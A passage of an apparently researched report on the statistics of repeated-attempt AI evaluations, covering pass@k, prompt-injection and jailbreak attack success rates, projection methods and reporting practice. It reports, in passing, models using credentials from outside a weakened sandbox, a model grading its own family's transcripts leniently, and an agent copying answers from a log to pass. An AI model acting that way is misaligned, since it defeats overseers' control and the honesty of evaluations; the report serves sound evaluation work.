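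No version of the calculation covers attackers who are better than the participants. An evaluator would also want to know how many of the emails the assistant read, because Google suspended the account for receiving so many messages.

A zero success rate can also depend on one setting. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in computer-use scenarios by giving Shade 200 attempts to refine its attacks. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, no attack succeeded even without additional safeguards. In the standard mode, the attacker succeeded 28.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the test with extended thinking, and planned stronger attacks. In the graphical-interface test of the next model, Opus 4.6, that VentureBeat reported, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, even though extended thinking was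 on. The attacks may have differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less secure, but it does show that a zero against one attacker guarantees little about another.

When a test covers many scenarios, the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate per scenario as well as per attempt. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 with the product's strongest safeguards on, all ten attempts failed in each of 129 scenarios. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23% per attempt. Treating each scenario as one result gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attacks would succeed. For new scenarios, 2.3% is the safer figure because attempts at the same scenario may all fail for the same reason.

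### Reading published curves against independence

Developers increasingly publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Comparing these rates with those expected from independent attempts shows how much the attempts overlap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks from the 2025 contest had at least one success 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38% with ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99% with 100.

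Ten attempts therefore achieved about as much as 8.5 independent ones, and a hundred about as much as 21. A simple mix of scenarios reproduces this pattern almost exactly. If 37% of scenarios were immune to all of the attacks and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Other mixes would also fit, but they would predict different success rates for larger numbers of attempts.

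The same calculation works for other published results. The last column shows how many independent attempts, each succeeding at the single-attempt rate, would give the observed result.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 2025 contest attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.5, 2025 contest attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% | 21 |
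| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% in 200 | 45% | 35 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | practically 100% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Arena attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% | 7 |
| Opus 4.8, Arena attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% | 11 |
| Opus 5, Arena attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% | 10 |

In the coding test, Shade could learn from its failures, which should have made its 200 attempts more effective than 200 independent ones. They were far less effective, so differences between scenarios must have outweighed whatever it learned. The equivalent numbers of independent attempts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are rough because the published rates are rounded. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the number for Opus 5 between 8 and 13.

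The three results for Arena attacks come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. That test used 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says were left after removing duplicates and selecting those that worked on many models. Each attempt therefore uses an attack already known to work, and should succeed more often than an ordinary participant's attempt. The Claude models had no additional safeguards, while models from other developers may have had some.

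Attack success rates against other models varied widely on the same test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5, 5.9% against Sonnet 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

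OpenAI's own tests rank its models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna did better. The order could differ because OpenAI used other attacks, or because Luna is weak in more scenarios, which repeated attempts expose. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

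Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 15 attacks are not repeats of the same text, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. They could still share a strategy.

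These news reports don't include the tracker's single-attempt rates, but we can bound them without knowing how the attempts depend on one another. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is between the average single-attempt rate, *s*, and *k* × *s*. So *s* is between 0.15% and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, and between 6.3% and 94.3% for Nemotron.

The tracker's 2.3% for Argon and the system card's 2.0% for Opus 5 may not be comparable. The system card used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further Arena rounds in April, June, July and August. Later rounds may have produced stronger attacks.

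### Successes concentrated in a few scenarios

Some system cards now report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. Each of the 14 scenarios had 200 attempts, and all 15 successes occurred in a single scenario, where the success rate was therefore 7.5%. If the successes had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios.

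The size of the gap between two models can also depend on which of the two measures is used. In the browser test with extended thinking and no safeguards, attackers succeeded on 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But they succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5. The attempt rates differ more because, within those scenarios, attacks worked about four times in ten against Opus 5 and just over one time in ten against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would therefore be much harder to breach for an attacker with one try, but only slightly harder for an attacker with ten.

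## Projecting from a few attempts to many

An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models process billions of requests a day, while evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands. Testing at the larger scale is rarely affordable. At $25 an attempt, 10,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $25 million. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 attempts per task on math and programming problems, but to limit the cost they made only 250 when an agent had to repair real software. Evaluators therefore try to project pass@k for large *k* from a much smaller number of attempts, *n*.

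The counting formula for pass@k doesn't work beyond *k* = *n*. Putting the overall success rate *s* into 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* instead gives a figure that is too high, as explained earlier. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition math, this predicts nearly 100% within 100 attempts, but the model solved 82.9% in the data of Brown and colleagues. Using each task's own observed rate, *c*/*n*, gives a figure that is too low, because the estimate for a task with no successes so far stays at zero for every *k*.

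### Why failures decline so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often kept rising all the way to 10,000 attempts. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Most of the curves roughly followed the formula

log(pass@k) ≈ −*A* × *k*^(−*B*),

where *A* and *B* are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. When pass@k is near 1, the negative of its logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − pass@k. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of *k*, which is called a power law. Some curves fitted poorly, including the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

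The pattern was puzzling because the chance of failing all *k* attempts at a single task should fall as (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. This exponential fall is much faster than the fall in the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that failure falls exponentially on each task and explained the slower average by the spread of difficulties. After *k* attempts, nearly all tasks with *p* well above 1/*k* have succeeded at least once, and hardly any with *p* well below 1/*k* have. The average failure rate is therefore close to the share of tasks with *p* below about 1/*k*. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/*k*, so does the average failure rate.

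The Beta distribution introduced earlier, with parameters *a* and *b*, has this property. The derivation takes four steps:

1. After *j* failures, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (*b* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*), which equals 1 − *a*/(*a* + *b* + *j*).
2. When *j* is large, this is close to 1 − *a*/*j*.
3. Going from *k* to 2*k* attempts multiplies the failure rate by *k* of these factors. Their product is about e^(−*a* × [1/*k* + … + 1/(2*k* − 1)]), and the sum in brackets is close to ln 2 for any large *k*. The product is therefore about 2^(−*a*).
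4. Since every doubling of *k* has the same effect, the failure rate is approximately *C* × *k*^(−*a*).

The constant *C* is Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the earlier example, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 2.7, *C* is 1.29, so the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 1.29 × 1,000^(−0.3), or 16%. If every task had the same 10% success probability, the failure rate would be practically zero. Bay and Yearick note that halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many when *a* is 0.3.

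The exponent *a* depends only on the hardest tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to a power of *p*. This explains an exception in earlier jailbreaking data, where the failure rate against Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power of *k*. Every request in the test eventually worked against that model, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

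### Projecting attack success with SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the power law to predict attack success rates. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make *n* attempts at each harmful request and count the successes.
2. Find the *a* and *b* that make these counts most probable. Under the Beta model, the probability of *c* successes in *n* attempts is proportional to B(*c* + *a*, *n* − *c* + *b*)/B(*a*, *b*), where B(*x*, *y*) = Γ(*x*)Γ(*y*)/Γ(*x* + *y*). Multiply this over all requests and let a computer search for the maximum. A request with no successes then counts as hard instead of impossible.
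3. Start from the measured failure rate at *n* attempts and extend it to the larger number, *N*:

1 − ASR@*N* = (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

The constant *C* cancels in the last step, so an error in *b* doesn't directly affect the projection. Repeating the step with the upper and lower confidence limits for *a* gives an interval for the projection, but it leaves out the sampling error in ASR@*n*. If requests received different numbers of attempts, the evaluator can calculate *C* from the fitted *a* and *b* instead.

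Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two scorers. They made 10,000 attempts at each request, then predicted ASR@1000 from a random 100 of them. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses each request's observed rate. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.

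This is good evidence that a tenfold projection can work when attempts are independent. But the true rate was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations, which makes a small error in percentage points easy to achieve. In one of these, 0.03% of requests withstood 1,000 attempts and SABER predicted 0.29%, about ten times as many. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and in a safety evaluation it is more dangerous to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it.

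The same experiments show why a ranking from single attempts can be wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM, which adds a specially generated string to the request, had a higher ASR@1 than randomly scrambling letters and capitals. By 15 attempts, scrambling was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted exponents, 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for scrambling, explain the reversal. With these exponents, making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate by about 31% for ADV-LLM and 57% for scrambling. ADV-LLM works often on some requests and almost never on others. The paper states at one point that a small exponent means rapid growth in risk, but its own formula implies that a small exponent means slow growth.

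### Spending extra attempts on hard tasks

Since the exponent depends on the hardest tasks, giving every task the same number of attempts wastes some of them. Whether a model succeeds at a task 25% or 75% of the time makes no difference to pass@1000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore always make the next attempt at the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. They then fit the Beta model to the counts as SABER does, which works even though the number of attempts varies between tasks.

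They also derived the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming the evaluator already knew each task's success probability *p*. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to √[*p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k* − 1)], which is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). For pass@1000, the most attempts should go to tasks at which the agent succeeds about once in 2,000 tries.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering math problems, programming contests and harmful requests. In one comparison, they gave each method a total of 10,000 attempts spread over a whole set of problems and used it to predict pass@k for larger *k*. Their method's predictions were the closest to the full records. The most common method, extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot, often predicted success rates above 100%.

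It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the choice of tasks, because Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate its effect on the real data. In a simulation with 64 tasks of evenly spread difficulty and only 256 attempts, choosing hard tasks reduced the typical error in pass@1000 from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. The gain was greatest when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones, and small when most tasks were hard, since few attempts could then be saved on easy tasks.

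The number of tasks matters too. When Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempts in total, they got the most precise estimate of the exponent from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. This result assumes the Beta model is correct.

### Forecasting rare behavior in deployment

Most requests in deployment are new rather than repeats from a fixed list, so Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst of many new requests is to produce a harmful reply. They had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

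The method doesn't need a harmful reply to occur during the test. For each request, the researchers calculated the probability that the target model would produce one specific harmful answer, which they could read from the model's internal probabilities. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. Fit that line.
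3. Extend the line to the score that only one request in 90,000, for example, should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Forecasts made from 1,000 requests were off by an average factor of about 20 when predicting the chance of at least one harmful answer in as many as 500,000 requests.

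Developers can use these forecasts to see that a danger will grow by several orders of magnitude, but the forecasts are too rough to support a precise limit. The main experiments also counted only one exact wording as harmful. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability of such a reply would exceed 50%. This repeated sampling takes more compute, but evaluators of agents would usually need it because an agent's success depends on many steps and has no single probability to read from the model.

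### What *n* attempts per task cannot settle

Each of these methods assumes a particular distribution of very small success probabilities, but the test provides little evidence about that distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that an evaluator with *n* attempts per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any *k* above *n*, even by adding more tasks.

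If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *c* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *c*) × *p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*), which contains no power of *p* higher than *p*^*n*. Results from unlimited tasks would therefore determine only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n* across tasks. For *k* above *n*, pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers, which can differ between two distributions of *p* that give identical test results. Testing more tasks makes the estimates of the first *n* averages more precise but doesn't add new ones.

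The earlier range of 30% to 55% for pass@10, when only the average success rate and the correlation are known, is the case *n* = 2. Sometimes two attempts per task are enough to determine pass@k exactly. If both attempts at the same task always had the same result, the agent would either always succeed or always fail at each task, and pass@k would be known for every *k*.

A model that fits the results of a few attempts well can still mispredict the results of many. Singh and Singh constructed two distributions of success rates across tasks that produce exactly the same results for 64 attempts per task. As the number of attempts *k* increases further, the failure rate eventually falls as a power of *k* for one distribution and exponentially for the other.

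To see how much this matters in practice, they reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' public data. They treated the success rates over 10,000 attempts as the truth and calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would still be possible if the results for 16 or 64 attempts per task were known perfectly.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Compatible with 16 per task | Compatible with 64 per task |
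|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition math, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School math, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With data from 16 attempts, the highest and lowest possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts differ by factors ranging from 1.5 for programming to over 2,600 for competition math with the larger model. But pass@1000 for competition math with that model is between 92.4% and practically 100%, and few decisions would depend on the difference. For programming, it is between 22.5% and 49.7%. A developer who wants to know how often an attacker will succeed would care more about the programming range, despite its smaller factor.

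With 64 attempts, the ranges almost disappear, which suggests that a moderate increase in attempts per task can be very valuable. But the calculation assumes unlimited tasks, and four sets of results from older models are too few to show that 64 is usually enough.

Singh and Singh also fitted the Beta model to the 64-attempt results. For competition math, it predicted failure rates about a third too high for the smaller model and 43% too high for the larger one. For school math, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, when the true rate was roughly 0.2%. One problem out of 127 caused this error. The model solved it on 13 of 10,000 attempts but solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth Beta curve cannot represent one isolated hard task. The Beta model could make the same error in a red-team exercise where one safeguard is much stronger than the others.

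### One projection worked both ways

Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts at each of many tasks, that 30% of the tasks fall at least once, and that the fitted exponent is 0.4. SABER's formula gives a failure rate at 1,000 attempts of

0.70 × (100/1,000)^0.4 = 0.70 × 0.398 = 0.279,

so it projects an ASR@1000 of 72%.

Without the Beta model, the evaluator can still calculate bounds that hold for any spread of success probabilities, provided that attempts at a task are independent:

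- The lowest possible value is 30%. It applies if the tasks that fell are easy and all the others are impossible.
- The highest is 97%. It applies if all tasks are equally hard. A thousand attempts are ten groups of 100, and each group fails entirely with probability 0.70, so all ten fail with probability 0.70^10, or 2.8%. By Jensen's inequality, differences between tasks can only raise this failure rate.

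The data are consistent with any ASR@1000 between 30% and 97%, and the estimate of 72% comes from the model. Sampling error widens the range. If the 30% came from 15 of 50 tasks, the 95% interval for ASR@100 would run from 18% to 45%, and the bounds for ASR@1000 would run from 18% to 99.7%.

These bounds use only the share of tasks with at least one success, and the number of successes on each task can narrow them. If all tasks were equally hard, each attempt would succeed 0.36% of the time, and fewer than 1% of tasks would have three or more successes in 100 attempts. An evaluator who sees many tasks with 20 or 50 successes can therefore rule out the upper extreme. The lower extreme is harder to exclude, because a task with a success probability of one in 5,000 will usually have no successes in 100 attempts, just like an impossible task.

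Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable tasks to the model. If half the tasks in the example were unbreakable and the exponent for the rest were still 0.4, the failure rate among breakable tasks would fall from 40% at 100 attempts to 16% at 1,000. ASR@1000 would then be 42% instead of 72%.

The published results for Claude Opus 4.5 also fit two models that project different success rates. The success rates given earlier were 33.6% at ten attempts and 63.0% at 100. If the failure rate falls as a power law, these results imply an exponent of 0.25 and a success rate of 79% at 1,000 attempts. If instead 37% of scenarios are immune, as in the mix described earlier, the success rate stays at 63%.

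An evaluator with 100 attempts per task can check the projection method without running more attempts, by fitting the model to ten attempts per task and comparing its prediction for 100 with the measured result. Failing this test is a strong reason to distrust the projection, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because tasks too hard for the agent to solve in 100 attempts have almost no effect on the test but may determine the result at 1,000 or 10,000.

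### When projection fails

Projection assumes that an attacker makes later attempts in the same way as earlier ones. An attacker who studies each refusal, obtains a better tool or thinks of a new strategy may succeed at tasks where the old attempts had no chance. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt to earlier results, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt and that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. If an attacker starts each sequence of tries fresh and learns in the same way each time, the evaluator can project from whole sequences instead of single tries, but the projection still won't cover strategies that nobody has tried.

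Hidden dependence between attempts can be just as misleading. The agent described earlier keeps one plan per session, and each plan has a 40% chance of being sound. A curve fitted to attempts within single sessions would correctly level off at 40%, but an attacker who started 1,000 new sessions would almost certainly succeed.

The false successes described earlier distort projections too, because the fitted model treats an impossible task with a few of them as merely hard.

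Tasks with no successes are the hardest to project. After 100 failures, a task's success probability could be zero or as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit), and at 3%, success within 1,000 attempts would be practically certain. If every task failed on every attempt, there are no successes from which to estimate the Beta model's exponent. Brown and colleagues found this with the older Pythia family of models, which solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

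Some tasks remain unsolved even in very large tests. In the programming data for Llama-3-70B, 87 of 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. Treating these problems as impossible gives a failure rate of 71.3% at 1,000 attempts, and treating them as very hard gives 67.8%, so the choice matters little at that scale. At a million attempts, the model might solve only the 38% of problems it has already solved, or it might solve nearly all 140, depending on the assumption.

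## Reporting results from many attempts

To judge an evaluation, readers need to see how the evaluator calculated the published percentage from individual attempts. A good report gives them enough information to recalculate that percentage or calculate a different one, such as the success rate for an attacker with fewer attempts.

### What a report should contain

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
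|---|---|
| Target quantity | "Solved 45% of tasks" could describe single attempts or at least one success in ten. |
| Scoring rule | Similarity between attempts lowers a maximum, raises the chance that all attempts succeed and leaves the expected mean unchanged. |
| *k*, fixed in advance | An evaluator who picks *k* after seeing the results can pick the value that favors a conclusion. |
| Attempts made and excluded | Leaving out crashes, refusals or cheating can change a result more than chance does. |
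| What varied between attempts | Attempts that differ only in their random seed provide no evidence about other prompts or strategies. |
| Budget per attempt | An agent that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million. |
| Success count for each task | A reader can use the counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any *k* up to the number of attempts. |
| Grouping unit | The width of an interval depends on whether it treats attempts, tasks or participants as separate evidence. |
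| Intraclass correlation | It shows how far the number of attempts overstates the precision of the average. |
| Intervals | Without them, a reader can't tell whether a gap between two models could be luck. |
| Scorer error | Over many attempts, even rare false passes can make an impossible task look solved. |
| Stopping rule | If attempts stop at the first success, dividing successes by attempts overstates a task's success rate. |
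| Projections, marked as such | A projected rate depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody has yet seen the agent solve. |

The stopping rule can greatly affect the observed success rate. If an agent succeeds on 10% of independent attempts at a task and the evaluator stops at the first success, the observed rate (one success divided by the number of attempts) averages about 26% over many such evaluations.

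A report should also define what counts as an attempt, because some harnesses retry automatically. The glossary in OpenAI's evaluation playbook lists retries as part of a harness. Repeating a failed command is part of one attempt, but a harness that restarts the whole task five times and submits the best result has made five attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the apparent pass@1 of 41% is actually a pass@5.

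Most items in the table come from a log with one row per attempt. Each row contains a task label, a group or session label, the start time, the outcome and the reason for any exclusion.

### A results paragraph written badly and well

In an invented evaluation, an agent makes ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. A poor report of the results might read:

> The agent solved 47.5% of the tasks. The margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, based on 400 attempts.

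A better report of the same evaluation would be longer:

> The agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 18 of 40 tasks, a pass@10 of 45% (95% interval: 31% to 60%). On average, 20.8% of single attempts succeeded (11% to 31%). Both intervals treat each task as one unit and apply to similar tasks. The number of successes was 0 on 22 tasks, 1 on six, 3 on four, 6 on three, 9 on three and 10 on two, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.61. The evaluators chose *k* = 10 in advance and made all ten attempts at every task, even after a success. Each attempt started from a clean environment, had a budget of 2 million tokens and differed from the others only in its random seed. A server fault stopped seven additional attempts before the agent had acted, and the evaluators replaced them. Reviewers read all 86 attempts that the automatic scorer passed and counted three, all on one task,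 as failures because the agent had copied the answer from a log file. They also read 40 randomly chosen failures and found no missed successes, so probably fewer than 7.2% of the failures the scorer recorded were really successes (95% upper limit). The evaluators made no projection beyond ten attempts.

The short version counts the task with the copied answer as solved, and it leaves out that one success in ten attempts was enough for a task to count. Its margin of error is calculated as if the 400 attempts were independent, although pass@10 has only one result per task. The correct margin is about 15 points.

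The sentence listing the success counts is especially useful. Readers concerned with an attacker who has five attempts can use it to calculate a pass@5 of 37%, and those concerned with reliability can see that all ten attempts succeeded on only 5% of tasks. The counts also show that six of the 18 solved tasks were solved in only one attempt, so some of them could easily go unsolved if the evaluation were repeated.

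### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains much of this information. It gives success rates for planted instructions at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. For attacks by Gray Swan's tool Shade, it gives both the share of attempts and the share of scenarios that succeeded, with and without additional safeguards. It also reports that Gray Swan did not retrain this attacker during the test, but had trained it against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios. The result may therefore not apply to other scenarios.

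The attack tables don't include the number of successes in each of the 40 scenarios, which is needed to calculate the correlation between attempts. When Fable 5.1 had no additional safeguards, Shade succeeded on 9.26% of 8,000 attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. If the successes were spread evenly over those 31 scenarios, the correlation would be 0.03. If they were as concentrated as possible, it would be 0.89. An attacker who made ten of these attempts in each scenario would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios if the successes were spread evenly, but in only 13% if they were concentrated.

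Several other results in the card have the same gap:

| Test | Published result | What a reader might ask | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests: 61 prompts, ten tries each | Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% | On how many prompts did the model fail to refuse at least once? | 6 to 59 |
| Firefox exploits: 50 starting points, five tries each | Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 tries | How many starting points led to an exploit at least once? | 27 to 50 |
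| Firefox exploits: 50 starting points, five tries each | Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 tries | How many starting points led to an exploit every time? | 45 to 49 |
| ExploitBench: 41 software flaws, ten runs each | Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs | How many flaws did it fully exploit at least once? | 23 to 41 |

Anthropic gives more information about which system it tested. When a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is a fair estimate for the combined product in these scenarios, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8. The 369 requests are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone, because the classifier determined which requests reached it.

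Reporting raw counts also lets readers see how few successes a low rate is based on. On Gray Swan's benchmark of planted instructions, the published attack success rate for Fable 5.1 is 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Anthropic's counts elsewhere in the text add up to five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.16%. Rounding also affects how correlated the attempts appear. With independent attempts, a rate of 0.1% would give 1.5% within 15, so the published 1.0% suggests some correlation. But the 0.07% calculated from the counts would give 1.0%, which suggests almost none.

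The attack tables contain no intervals, although the same card gives margins of error for its tests on election-related requests. Anthropic does note that the difference between two and five successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts is indistinguishable from noise.

A result can also change because the test has changed. In this card, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% in the earlier card for that model. Between the two cards, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with the fallback to older models, so the increase is not evidence that the model became less secure. Each result needs a benchmark version listed with it, as well as a model version.

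Scorer error deserves more attention in ExploitGym, one of the card's hacking tests. An agent must exploit one specified flaw, and the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used that flaw. Researchers compared this kind of judge with expert-reviewed transcripts, but its error rate may differ between models. Anthropic also reports in the card that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Evaluators should therefore report each judge's error rate or use the same independent judge for every model.

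Anthropic also discloses mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the older Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections, including corrections to figures that had the wrong model name. Other evaluators could do the same, since readers who have already used a result need to know that it changed.

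Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, across more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If each scenario counts once and the scenarios are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 3% is about 0.6 points. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore easily be chance, but the improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be.

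### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how well the model resists repeated attempts. If a single try gets past the model 8.5% of the time, five independent tries at the same request would succeed at least once between 8.5% and 36% of the time, depending on how much the chance of success varies between requests.

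A score of 100% can be ambiguous too. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, while Anthropic reports three different results on the same benchmark: the average number of steps toward an exploit, the percentage of steps reached in three randomly chosen trials, and the number of runs that ended in a full exploit. Readers need to know which of these measures OpenAI used before comparing its 100% with Mythos 5.1's 222 full exploits in 410 runs.

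To study behavior in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the tasks were independent, a test of this size would have a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a behavior that occurs once in 18,000 tasks. But tasks from the same project or engineer may resemble one another, so the choice of grouping unit matters even when no task is repeated.

### Irregular's hacking tests

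The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both average success rates and the number of challenges solved at least once. In a set of 22 short challenges, the model solved 20 at least once. Its average success rate was 100% on network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on evading detection. Unless the two perfect scores are rounded, all the model's failures, including both unsolved challenges, were in the evasion group, which the count of 20 out of 22 would not show on its own.

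GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten longer scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59% across all ten. Irregular doesn't state how many attempts the model made at each scenario, so the one unsolved scenario is hard to interpret. After three independent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success probability would be 63%, while after 20 it would be 14%.

In Irregular's largest test, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The gap is nearly six standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation if both models had the same number of attempts. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts each model had, or whether one success was enough to count a challenge as solved.

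### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

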